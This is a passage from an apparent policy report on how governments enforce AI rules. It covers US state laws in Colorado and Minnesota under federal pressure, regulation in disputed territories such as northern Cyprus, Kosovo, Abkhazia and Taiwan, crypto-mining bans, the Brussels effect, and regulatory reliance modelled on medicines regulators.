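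But a weak argument can still change what companies do. The law firm Steptoe (2026) advised readers to consider whether obeying state AI laws could materially affect what users expect of a model's answers. A company in Colorado now has to satisfy the state while keeping a record that would satisfy a federal agency hostile to the state's law. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version, so companies do not know how long they will need to do both.

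### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota also passed an AI law in the spring of 2026, banning "nudification" technology, which alters a photograph of a person to add realistic intimate body parts that the original did not show. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. If the courts count each image as a violation, an investigator could establish $50 million in liability in an afternoon by getting a tool to produce 100 images.

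Musk's company xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July, arguing that the ban restricts speech because of its content and is too broad, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Two days later it asked the court to stop the law from taking effect on 1 August. The judge refused because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. On 4 September the judge also refused a longer injunction, citing the same delay and finding that xAI would suffer no irreparable harm.

 

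The court added that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state.

### What the two state laws can show

Precise bans may survive federal pressure where broad duties do not, partly because violations are easier to prove. Anyone can test a nudification tool by uploading a picture. To show that a company failed to take reasonable care against discrimination, a state usually needs the company's own records, and then has to argue about what is reasonable. A ban also creates less paperwork for companies to object to.

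But the two laws differed in much more than precision. Minnesota faced less pressure because the White House had promised to spare laws that protect consumers and children, and because few politicians want to defend fake nude pictures. Opponents had two years to lobby before Colorado's law was due to start, but three months before Minnesota's. And Colorado's governor had doubts about his state's law long before Trump's order.

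Minnesota's win is also limited, because the court did not discuss whether the ban is constitutional and xAI appealed the same day. The ban's precision may even count against it on the constitutional question, since it directly restricts a kind of image, and American courts are strictest with laws that single out expression by its content. A duty to test lending software, by contrast, mostly regulates conduct.

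In a third case, Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill that requires developers of the most advanced models to write protocols against catastrophes and hire an independent auditor, according to ABC News. These duties are broad, and the bill passed six months into the same federal campaign. A better test would compare all state AI bills since the order by subject as well as precision. It would also count penalties, since a law that survives in court may still go unenforced.

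### One rule or several

Defenders of overlap often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Colorado's experiment ended too early to show other states whether yearly assessments catch discrimination, though they did learn how hard it is to pass such a law.

Better evidence supports the argument that one government can act when another fails. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, but Texas had a law on biometric data, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over its use of facial recognition. Prosecutors in the Kurdistan Region likewise had a 2008 regional law to use while the federal cybercrime bill stalled.

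The five-step chain gives a rough estimate of how much a second enforcer helps. If one government succeeds in 7.8% of cases, two acting independently would together succeed in about 15%. But if the dispute over who is in charge lowers each government's chances at legal reach and order from 60% to 40%, each succeeds in only 3.5% of cases and the two together in 6.8%, which is worse than one undisputed government acting alone. In this example, overlap helps only if each government keeps more than about half of its original chance of success. The United States probably meets this condition, because courts settle disputes between the states and Washington and both sides obey, but Iraq may well not.

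The case for uniformity is mostly about cost. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants one federal law to displace the states' laws. Running a different discrimination test for each state would be a real cost for a small provider, but much less of one for a company like Meta. However, the argument depends on the federal law existing. Without it, removing the state laws would leave every state without these rules.

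Congress has been trying to write a federal AI law. In June two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Leading members of both parties criticised it. In July they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

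The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The bill would leave alone state rules on how companies use AI and laws that protect minors, so Colorado's law would probably survive. Minnesota's ban has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

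Under the proposal, the federal government would write the rules, but any state attorney general who opted in would receive the reports and could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. Companies would have a single set of duties, and states could keep enforcing them even if a federal administration lost interest. The weakness is that states could not fix a bad rule, and on the subjects the federal rules covered, they could not act against a developer that met a lax standard.

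The bill's prospects are poor for now, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a rival draft by September that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result will not end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard.

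Iraq could borrow the model of two authorities enforcing one text more easily than it could settle the meaning of Article 110. The federal commission and the regional ministry would enforce the same duties, each against the companies within its reach, and share what they found. This would not have worked against Korek, because the regional government in Erbil sided with the company, but that government is unlikely to side with a foreign provider of credit-scoring software.

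## Territory whose government is disputed

Baghdad and Erbil disagree about who may regulate, but both rely on the same constitution and accept that the Kurdistan Region belongs to Iraq. In northern Cyprus, Kosovo and Abkhazia, the parties disagree about which state the territory belongs to. They have no common text to argue from and no court whose rulings both accept as final.

### Law without officials, officials without treaties

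Recognition is one state's decision to treat a body as a state, or as the government of one. Each state decides for itself. Germany, for example, regards Kosovo as a country, while Spain regards it as part of Serbia. Control depends on facts such as whose police patrol the streets and whose inspectors can enter an office.

Suppose a lender in a disputed territory uses the untested credit-scoring tool from country A. The recognised government's law formally covers the lender, and country A's justice ministry will consider that government's requests for evidence. But the recognised government's officials cannot enter the lender's office, and the lender ignores their orders. The de facto authority can shut the lender down, but it may get no evidence from country A because it is outside most treaties on legal assistance. The two governments could complete all five steps of enforcement together,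 but either one acting alone will usually be unable to.

| Territory | Position of the authority in control | Position of the rival claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Cyprus | An independent state since 1983, which only Turkey recognises | The Republic of Cyprus regards it as its own territory under Turkish occupation |
| Kosovo | An independent state since 2008, which more than 100 states recognise | Serbia regards it as a Serbian province and cites a 1999 UN resolution |
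| Abkhazia | An independent state, which Russia and a few others recognise | Georgia regards it as Georgian territory under Russian occupation |
| Houthi-held Yemen | The Houthis claim to govern all of Yemen | The government that most states recognise regards them as rebels |

Turkish Cypriot leaders add that the power-sharing republic of 1960 broke down within a few years and that Greek Cypriots alone have run it since. Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus and wants a two-state settlement. The European Commission criticised this position again in November 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU Commission calls on Turkey to reaffirm commitment to Cyprus* (2025).

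### Trade across a line where EU law stops

When Cyprus joined the European Union in 2004, the whole island became EU territory, but the EU's *Protocol No 10 on Cyprus* (2003) suspends EU law wherever the Republic's government "does not exercise effective control". The AI Act therefore binds a bank in the south of Nicosia but not one a few streets further north. The Republic at least does not have to enforce EU rules in places its officials cannot go.

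Farmers and manufacturers in the north still want to sell to the south. A separate EU regulation lets their goods cross the ceasefire line, the Green Line, with a document from the Turkish Cypriot Chamber of Commerce. The chamber is a business association, so southern officials can accept its paperwork without dealing with a government they don't recognise. According to the European Commission's *Twenty-second report on the implementation of Council Regulation (EC) No 866/2004* (2026), outsiders carry out the checks. Experts from EU member states travel north to inspect potatoes, sample honey and list the fishing boats whose catch may cross. Bureau Veritas, a private inspection company, has checked halloumi cheese on both sides of the line since 2021.

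Goods worth €14.4 million crossed from north to south in Cyprus in 2025, 5.3% less than the year before. The Commission had approved honey, but nobody traded any. Only four Turkish Cypriot producers had joined the halloumi scheme by the end of the year, according to Politis' *EU Funding for Turkish Cypriot Community Tops €760m*. Traders have difficulty with certificates, but they also cannot transfer money between banks on the two sides, and northern prices have risen. In 2025 the Republic rejected a consignment of sinks and one of paint because their performance certificates were wrong. An AI tool sold online, however, does not go through a crossing point where officials could check it.

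### When foreigners may accept an unrecognised authority's papers

The main legal authority on dealing with a disputed government is the advisory opinion on Namibia by the International Court of Justice (1971). South Africa governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate and stayed after the UN ended the mandate in 1966. In 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal and asked the Court what other states had to do. The Court advised that states must avoid dealings that would imply recognition of South Africa's rule or entrench it. But it made an exception for acts, such as registering births and marriages, that outsiders could disregard "only to the detriment of the inhabitants". Lawyers call this the Namibia exception.

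The exception reached European trade law in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1994), a European Court of Justice case usually known as *Anastasiou*. Growers in the south of Cyprus had sued the British agriculture ministry for admitting citrus fruit and potatoes from the north with certificates that the Republic of Cyprus had not issued. Britain and the European Commission argued that the northern checks were just as dependable and that refusing the certificates would discriminate against northern farmers. The Commission also relied on the Namibia opinion.

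The judges rejected all of this. They reasoned that an importing country accepts a certificate because it can go back to the issuer when a consignment looks wrong, and that European officials could not do this with an authority their governments did not recognise. They dismissed the comparison with Namibia in one paragraph, saying the two situations differed in law and in fact. Britain had changed its practice by 21 July, 16 days after the judgment (Hansard (1994)).

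The reasoning in *Anastasiou* is partly circular, since officials could not make enquiries in the north mainly because their governments had chosen not to. Ten years later, the Green Line arrangements showed that a chamber of commerce and visiting inspectors could do much of this work. But those arrangements rested on EU legislation, and a regulator that accepted documents from the north on its own initiative would still be in conflict with *Anastasiou*.

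An AI certificate from an unrecognised authority would probably fail for the same reason if a company used it to enter a foreign market. A birth certificate protects the person it describes, whereas a certificate for lending software mostly helps the company that sells it. The foreign regulator would also need to ask follow-up questions, especially after a software update.

The exception fits better when the case concerns something that happened inside the territory. Suppose an unrecognised health ministry approves an AI tool that reads X-rays, a doctor there uses it, and a patient later sues the doctor abroad. A court that treated the approval as void would penalise the doctor for obeying the only regulator in the area, and other doctors might stop using approved tools. No court has decided such a case, but this harm to residents is much closer to what the judges had in mind in 1971.

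Under the EU's AI Act, exporters can often avoid the question because most assess their own systems. A developer in northern Cyprus could do the same, and regulators would send their questions to its authorised representative inside the Union. If the law requires outside assessment, a recognised assessor from an EU state could travel north, as Bureau Veritas does. However, the developer would be based on EU territory where EU law does not apply, so a lawyer would have to establish whether the rules for foreign providers cover it.

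### A murder inquiry across the Green Line

An incident report, unlike a certificate, is only a request to look into some facts. A court has dealt with that kind of exchange across the Green Line in a murder case.

On 15 January 2005 police found Elmas, Zerrin and Eylül Güzelyurtlu, a Turkish Cypriot family who had moved to the south of Cyprus, shot dead on the motorway from Nicosia to Larnaca. Cypriot investigators identified eight suspects, three of them by DNA, but most were in the north or in Turkey. The northern authorities had detained several of them and wanted the evidence to put them on trial, but Cyprus wanted the suspects handed over.

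UN peacekeepers carried messages between Cyprus and the north. Cyprus sent the DNA results through them but withheld the rest of the file because the north would not promise to surrender anyone. In November 2008 an usher from the Cypriot embassy in Athens left extradition requests with a guard at the Turkish embassy there. A week later a Turkish embassy employee returned the envelope without an answer.

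The victims' relatives sued Cyprus and Turkey. In 2017 a seven-judge panel of the European Court of Human Rights found both at fault, with two judges dissenting on Cyprus. On appeal, in *Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019), the court cleared Cyprus by 15 votes to two and unanimously found against Turkey. It held that the right to life requires a state investigating an unlawful killing to seek help from other states, and requires those states to give it. Where governments have no diplomatic relations, they may have to use informal or indirect channels, such as a third state or an international organisation.

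The duty requires only reasonable efforts, though, not a result. Turkey breached it by not giving a reasoned reply, and the court found it unnecessary to decide whether Turkey should have extradited anyone. Cyprus was entitled to withhold the full file because sending it would in effect have transferred the trial to the northern courts. Fourteen years after the murders, the court ordered Turkey to pay each of the seven relatives €8,500.

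Passing on an AI incident report should be lawful under this reasoning. The judges repeated an earlier finding that unofficial contacts between police or prosecutors, limited to fighting crime, do not amount to support for a separatist authority. If a hospital in northern Cyprus found that its triage software had sent heart patients home, and a hospital in Larnaca used the same product, officials could pass the warning south without conceding anything about statehood. The south would not need to accept their conclusions, because the Larnaca hospital could test its own copy.

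A duty to send the report is much harder to establish. The ruling concerned murder, and it is uncertain whether it extends to deaths caused by negligent software design. It does not cover a borrower who lost money, and it binds only states that are party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Incident reporting will therefore depend mostly on goodwill and on having somewhere to send reports. Cyprus already has the beginnings of a channel. Greek and Turkish Cypriot representatives exchange information on crime in two joint contact rooms, which are an extension of a committee under UN auspices. Adding product safety to their work would need much less negotiation than recognising a certificate.

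The Namibia opinion also helps a state harmed by acts in a disputed territory. The judges held that a state is liable for acts that harm other states if it physically controls the territory they come from, whether or not it has a lawful claim to that territory. A government that finances and protects an unrecognised authority may therefore be liable for what it allows there, at least where its control is as clear as South Africa's was.

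### A dialling code for Kosovo

For years after Kosovo declared independence, callers reached its landlines through Serbia's code, +381, and its mobile phones through the codes of Monaco or Slovenia. Local media put the annual cost of borrowing the mobile codes at €9 million for Vala, the largest mobile operator, and €1 million for its rival IPKO (SeeNews, *Pristina, Belgrade make progress in dialogue on Kosovo intl phone code*). Kosovo needed Serbia's consent to get its own code because the International Telecommunication Union, which allocates them, is a UN agency for member states (Dialogue Info). Meanwhile, operators without a Kosovo licence served Serb-majority areas (BFPE).

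Kosovo wanted Serbia to agree to a dialling code for it, and Serbia wanted Kosovo to license a Serbian operator. EU mediators got the two sides to a telecoms agreement in 2013 and an action plan in 2015, but neither wanted to move first. According to conclusions published by the Government of Serbia, they solved this in November 2016 by agreeing that Kosovo would deliver the licences to the EU mediator by 29 November. Both sides would then check the drafts, including Serbia's letter to the ITU, and if everything matched, Serbia would send the letter by 3 December. On 15 December the ITU allocated +383, and the EU handed the licences to mts d.o.o., a subsidiary of Serbia's state telecoms company, on the same day (EEAS, *EU-facilitated Belgrade-Pristina Dialogue*, 2016).

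Austria formally requested the telephone code +383 on behalf of both sides. The ITU's bulletin assigned it to Kosovo "with the agreement of the Administration of the Republic of Serbia", but the two governments described the assignment differently. Kosovo's minister for the talks, Edita Tahiri, called it a historic achievement, while the Serbian official Marko Djuric described the code as Serbia's property (UNMIK's *+383 geographic area code assigned to Kosovo*). Djuric compared it to the separate codes of Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to Prishtina Insight.

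Vague wording about Meta's duties weakened Nigeria's settlement with the company. Kosovo's phone code deal was vague only about Kosovo's status, and it set out the licences, dates and documents exactly. It also brought a Serbian state-owned company under Kosovo law for the first time, according to one of the negotiators in Prishtina Insight's *A code for Kosovo*. A similar deal could put a Serbian bank's lending software under Kosovo's rules through a local subsidiary. But the phone code took almost six years to negotiate, and an AI product would be several generations out of date by then.

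### Two telecom authorities in Yemen

Yemen has had no such deal. The Houthi movement took the capital, Sana'a, in 2014 and gained control of the telecom ministry, the main internet provider, YemenNet, and the country's .ye domain. The recognised government moved to Aden and in 2018 launched its own provider, AdenNet. MTN, which had stayed in Nigeria because the market was too valuable to leave, left Yemen in 2021, passing its majority stake to an Omani investor.

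Starlink began service in Yemen in September 2024 with the recognised government's permission. The Houthi telecom ministry denounced the service and warned people not to use it. Because Starlink needs no masts in Sana'a, the Houthis have no licence they can threaten to revoke and can act only against users, by seizing their dishes or arresting them. The recognised government can negotiate with the company but cannot protect Starlink's customers in Sana'a.

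Sanctions make it easier for a company to decide whose rules to follow. The United States has listed the Houthis as a foreign terrorist organisation since March 2025, so an American AI provider that paid them a licence fee or a fine would risk prosecution at home. The provider would therefore be unlikely to support even a sensible Houthi rule on AI, such as one against faking medical advice.

### Personal data that crosses disputed lines

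EU data protection law allows personal data to move freely to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. Israel has had that status since 2011, and the Commission confirmed it in January 2024 (law.co.il's *EU Adeuqacy renews for Israel and 10 more countries* (2024)). The decision covers Israel "as defined in accordance with international law", and the Commission takes no position in it on the legal status of Gaza, the Golan Heights, East Jerusalem or the rest of the West Bank (European Commission). Israel disputes that the West Bank is occupied and treats East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights as its own territory.

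In practice a German company can send customer files to Tel Aviv as easily as to Paris. If it sends them to a contractor in a West Bank settlement, it should use another legal basis, such as a contract with standard privacy terms, because the EU does not regard the settlement as part of Israel. The wording spared the Commission a dispute about borders but left companies to check where their data goes. A customer cannot easily see whether a contractor's staff or servers are in Israel or in a settlement, and the contractor has no reason to volunteer it. Campaigners challenged Israel's status as a whole in a letter of June 2025 (Statewatch (2025)).

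The authorities in northern Cyprus regulate transfers in the other direction. Cyprus FAQ's *The TRNC Introduces Paid "License for Transferring Personal Data" to Other Countries* (2024) reports that since August 2024 anyone sending personal data abroad has needed a paid licence from the local data protection council and the consent of the person concerned. The council can probably enforce this rule against a local hotel, but probably not against the American company whose chatbot the guests use. Its one obvious foreign partner is Turkey, whose data authority signed a cooperation protocol with its northern Cypriot counterpart in April 2024 (DataGuidance's *Turkey* (2024)).

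### Bans on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers day and night to earn new coins, so they look for cheap electricity, which unrecognised or disputed territories often have. Abkhazia and Kosovo have both banned mining to protect their power supply, and the results of those bans are the closest evidence on whether anyone can police large-scale computing in such places.

Abkhazia banned crypto mining in 2018. The ban at first applied only to power from the public grid and exempted private power plants, according to Interfax (2024). By 2021 the authorities had seized 6,000 machines, and the president said they had closed practically all the large farms, but officials admitted that the ban had largely failed (Digital Money Box's *Abkhazia Seizes 6,000 Mining Devices but Fails to Disrupt Crypto Mining*). In 2023 the authorities inspected 1,141 addresses and seized 3,284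 machines, about three per address (Abkhaz World's *Over 600 Crypto Mining Devices Seized in Abkhazia Since Start of 2024* (2024)).

The power saved by seizing crypto mining machines can be compared with Abkhazia's total use. Police in the Ochamchira district found 49 machines drawing about 162 kilowatts from an illegal connection (Caucasian Knot, *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia*). That is 3.3 kilowatts per machine, or 79 kilowatt-hours a day. At one point Abkhazia was using 7.8 million kilowatt-hours a day (Abkhaz World, *Over 1,000 Crypto Mining Devices Confiscated in Abkhazia Within Three-Week Period*).

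| Machines found | Period | Power used per day (kWh) | Share of 7.8 million kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Up to 2021 | 476,000 | 6.1% |
| 3,284 | 2023 | 261,000 | 3.3% |
| 2,059 | 2024 | 163,000 | 2.1% |
| 93 | Early 2025 | 7,400 | 0.1% |

These estimates are generous, because older machines use less power. In 2025 a minister reported that daily consumption had fallen from 10 million to 5.5 million kilowatt-hours (Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining* (2025)). He attributed the fall to warmer weather and said mining was continuing. The 93 machines seized that year would explain less than 0.2% of the fall.

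Many of the remaining miners are households. One man told JAMnews (*Abkhazia's "crypto curse"*) that he ran a single 3.5-kilowatt machine on his balcony and switched off a heater to compensate. Police came while he was at work, and television showed his home in a crime bulletin. Investigators have also found mining equipment among officials, and villagers have protested over confiscated machines (ForkLog). In December 2024 legislators were debating a stricter ban, with prison terms, when one of them shot another dead outside the parliament. The motive was unclear, but the shooting came during an economic crisis, after Russia had cut off financial aid and left Abkhazia largely without electricity (Benson 2024, *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side*).

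Russia supplied 6.4 million of the 7.8 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in Abkhaz World's figures. It therefore has far more leverage over computing in Abkhazia than the Abkhaz police do, although cutting off the electricity to stop cryptocurrency miners would also cut off hospitals and homes.

Kosovo banned cryptocurrency mining in January 2022 during a winter power shortage. Days later, police seized 272 machines in Leposavić, a Serb-majority town in the north (Prishtina Insight (2022)). The finance minister estimated that the machines used as much electricity as 500 homes, worth €60,000 to €120,000 a month (RFE/RL). Raids in Zubin Potok, also in the north, yielded another 174 machines on 14 April 2023 and 20 more two days later, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kosovo seizes nearly 200 crypto mining devices in Serb majority north*. In January 2024, police seized 59 machines from two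 houses in the north (Periskopi's *Kosovo police intervene in two houses in the north*).

Cryptocurrency mining was popular in northern Kosovo because residents had not paid for electricity since the war. Unpaid electricity and water bills in the four northern municipalities reportedly exceeded €300 million, and police raids on miners set off a dispute with the Serbian government (Bitcoin News' *Police in Kosovo Seize Crypto Mining Rigs From Serbs*). Enforcement was easier when residents asked for it. In Zubin Potok, neighbours complained that power problems were damaging their appliances, and police found 11 mining machines in a house (Euronews Albania's *Police confiscate cryptocurrency production equipment in Zubin Potok*).

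Charging for electricity would remove the reason to mine cryptocurrency without anyone entering a house. Kosovo took a step towards this by licensing Elektrosever, a subsidiary of Serbia's state power company, the same method it had used for phone service. Elektrosever began billing northern customers in 2024. No published figures show whether mining fell afterwards.

Some de facto authorities try to attract cryptocurrency miners. Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, legalised mining in 2018 and advertised power to foreign miners at $0.043 per kilowatt-hour, which it could afford because Russia supplied free gas (RUSI's *The Other Bitcoin Boom*). The gas stopped in January 2025, and much of the region lost its heating.

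A large AI data centre would be much easier to find than a cryptocurrency miner on a balcony. A 100-megawatt data centre would use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, almost a third of Abkhazia's consumption in the table. Its electricity supplier would know about it, so it could operate only with the consent of the de facto authority and probably of its foreign backer. Small-scale AI use is more like cryptocurrency mining. A server with eight advanced AI chips draws around 10 kilowatts, as much as three mining machines, and could run an open-weight model for a fraud gang from a garage. Abkhazia's seven years of raids suggest that police will find some of these servers and miss many, particularly if officials own some of them.

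### Taiwan, a capable government outside the treaties

Taiwan's government does not have these problems with control. It runs a rich democracy of 23 million people with independent courts and experienced regulators. Beijing claims the island as a province of China, while Taipei says that the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, is a sovereign state and that the People's Republic has never governed the island. Only about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and it has no seat at the UN. It therefore cannot join UN agencies such as the ITU or treaties that only states may sign, including the UN Convention against Cybercrime.

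Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect on 14 January 2026. Tseng and Cheng (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, list research, digital equality and the protection of fundamental rights among its aims. Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, point out that the Act is a set of guiding principles and imposes no obligations on the private sector. A credit-scoring company, for example, could not breach it, so the Act does not yet test enforcement.

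Binding rules would have to come from sector regulators. Taiwan's digital ministry has issued version 1.0 of a risk classification framework under Article 16 of the Act, according to Morrison Foerster. The framework is meant to give other ministries a common language as they identify risky uses in their own fields, which is their responsibility (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*). A committee under the premier coordinates the work and first met on 23 June 2026 (IFLR, *From principles to practice*, 2026). Taiwan also amended its privacy law in November 2025 to replace several regulators with a single commission, which had not yet opened when Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) described the plan.

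Once Taiwan has binding AI duties, it will be able to enforce them against local banks and hospitals at least as well as most EU states can, but it will need other methods when the evidence is abroad. Taiwan and the United States exchange evidence in criminal cases under a 2002 agreement between two nominally private offices that do the work of embassies. In northern Cyprus, a chamber of commerce handles paperwork in a similar way. Taiwan also belongs to the World Trade Organization, which admits customs territories as well as states. An international scheme for sharing AI incidents could copy that membership rule. If it admitted only UN members, it would exclude Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made.

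## Relying on enforcement done elsewhere

Outside experts check the honey and halloumi that cross the Green Line, because officials from the south of Cyprus cannot inspect farms in the north. A government that lacks inspectors or leverage could similarly rely on others to help enforce AI rules. It can benefit from changes companies have already made for a stricter government, accept a stronger regulator's assessment, or share the work with its neighbours. If companies build a foreign rule into every copy of a product, the state gets compliance without bringing a case. Another regulator's assessment helps only with detecting and proving violations, so the state still has to issue orders and get companies to obey them.

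### Foreign rules built into global products

Columbia law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad through the market. A company that wants European customers has to meet EU rules, and if one global product is cheaper than two versions, people elsewhere get the European version too. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this a de facto effect and use "de jure effect" for cases where other governments copy the EU's law. A weak state gains more from the de facto effect, since a copied law still needs a local regulator.

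Privacy law is the usual example. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot companies still use the terms of the EU's data protection law in their privacy policies. It found little sign of the AI Act, which only Mistral, a French company, mentioned explicitly, in a supplementary document. But a privacy policy is not where one would expect to find evidence of compliance with an AI safety law, and using European terms does not guarantee that a company treats users elsewhere as well as it treats Europeans. Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta partly for treating Nigerians worse than users in other countries.

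Researchers disagree about whether the effect will work for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two main arguments. In April 2026 Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued that companies can meet the EU's AI rules for Europeans alone. Data protection law forced them to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and they then had no reason to run weaker systems elsewhere. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same in every market. Only the paperwork changes, so a provider can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum.

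Iradukunda had argued the opposite in an October 2025 post for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. Companies sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models voluntarily, to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Iradukunda argued that the code's safety measures all apply to the model itself and that a separate model for each market would cost too much, so the code would set the standard worldwide for every company that signs it.

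The two positions are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself. His argument fits the credit-scoring tool well, because the provider can test the tool for discrimination and send the records to lenders in the EU, then sell it in a smaller country without those records.

For general-purpose models, whether safety rules enforced in one country protect users elsewhere depends on where each safety measure is applied. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering and cleaning the training data among the measures a signatory to the code of practice can use. If a developer removes instructions for making a weapon from that data, users in every country get a model that wasn't trained on them. But the code also allows filters on what users type and what the model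 answers, which run alongside the model and can be switched on country by country. X did much the same with Grok in January 2026, when it promised limits on sexualised images only where such images are illegal.

A company's reasons for keeping a filter on also differ by type of harm. A virus engineered with a model's help in one country could spread to Europe, so a developer that must protect Europeans needs to keep its filter against such requests on everywhere. A fake nude picture of a Malaysian student does not put anyone in Europe at risk. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to protect small countries better against catastrophes that would cross borders than against harms confined to their own residents.

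How much the code helps other countries also depends on who has signed it. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (August 2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed and Google had committed to signing, but Meta had not. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that do not sign must still obey the EU AI Act in Europe, but a country whose businesses mostly use Chinese open-weight models can expect little from the code.

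Governments have been slow to copy the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found Peru to be the main imitator, with Canada and Brazil drafting similar laws. Canada's bill has stalled, though Kazakhstan and Vietnam now have risk-based laws in force. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad is better described as "experimentalist governance", in which the EU's approach is one among several and regulators learn from each other's results. This kind of influence is more useful to governments with results to share than to those that hoped to benefit from European rules without acting themselves.

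### How medicines regulators borrow assessments

Regulatory reliance means that a regulator uses another's assessment instead of doing its own, but still makes the final decision and answers for it. Medicines regulators have the longest experience with it. The World Health Organization (WHO) checks certain medicines and the factories that make them, which it calls prequalification. A national regulator can then skip its own full assessment and factory inspection. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* explains that a regulator that agrees to this procedure commits to deciding within 90 days of getting access to WHO's reports.

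In southern Africa, regulators also share the work of assessing medicines that WHO has not covered. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started the ZAZIBONA scheme in October 2013. All four had large backlogs, kept losing staff and lacked the expertise to assess certain medicines, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*.

*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scheme works. A company submits the same application to at least two active member countries and pays each its usual fee. One country writes the first review, another writes a second, and WHO checks the quality of both. Assessors from all the members discuss the reviews at a quarterly meeting and the group makes a recommendation, but each country makes its own decision. Only countries with a suitable law and their own assessors or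 inspectors can be active members, and the others attend as observers.

By October 2019 the scheme had taken on 289 products and finished with 203. It recommended 56% of the 203 and rejected 20%, and companies withdrew the rest. The median time to a recommendation was nine months in most years, matching the target, but doubled to 18 months in 2018. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* reports that by December 2021 the scheme had assessed 333 applications in a median of 12 months, much shorter than some members' national procedures.

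These figures make the scheme look faster than it was, because they count time only up to the recommendation. Some countries then sent companies their questions late or not at all, so a medicine that passed the joint review could reach the member countries at quite different times. Most countries also tracked applications by hand. *Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency* notes that the South African regulator's median time for new active substances is almost five times ZAZIBONA's target of 330 days. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because it compares a target with an actual time and because 95% of ZAZIBONA's products were generic copies of existing medicines.

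*Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* describes a pilot in which 19 countries received the same package of documents on a new use for an existing cancer medicine. They received it in autumn 2024, and 15 had approved the new use by May 2025. Oman took one week, against a standard time of eight months, and Thailand took three months, against a standard 12. Nigeria took seven months, longer than its standard three. These comparisons use official timetables, which may differ from how long a normal application would have taken. But Nigeria's result at least shows that relying on another regulator's assessment does not help if the application is left waiting.

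A regulator that relies on others also has to know whose work to trust. *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (Khadem Broojerdi, Salvati and colleagues, 2024) describes how WHO introduced a tool for scoring regulators in 2016 and later used it to build a list of approved authorities. Singapore's regulator is on that list. According to *From benchmarking to global leadership*, nine authorities now treat Singapore's regulator as a reference, including those of Egypt, the Philippines, Uzbekistan, Australia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Since regulators in rich countries rely on others too, reliance by a regulator in a poor country is not a sign of failure.

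### What reliance would need for AI

The biggest obstacle is that few official assessments exist to rely on. A medicines agency examines a drug before anyone can sell it, but under the EU's AI Act the provider of a credit-scoring tool assesses its own product. European regulators would therefore probably have no assessment of the tool to share with a regulator in Harare. They may examine some tools once those rules start to apply in December 2027. Regulators could start relying on foreign assessments sooner for medical software, since device regulators in the United States and Europe already review many AI products that read scans. This could also work for general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Office and several national AI safety institutes can test.

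The next problem is getting the reports. In *Reliance into Action*, more than half of the drug companies surveyed said the need for an unredacted assessment report stood in the way of reliance, and about a third named the lack of a confidentiality agreement between the two regulators. AI test reports may be harder to share, because they can contain trade secrets and instructions for getting a model to do something dangerous.

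In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) proposes a standard summary of a model's safety tests that any regulator could read. It would give the exact version of the model, how much access the testers had, how they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. Regulators would not have to agree on how safe is safe enough. A regulator in Canberra, for example, could use a European summary to decide whether the tests met its own standard. Christoph admits that qualified evaluators are scarce and that there are no agreed testing methods yet, so the early summaries might be hard to compare.

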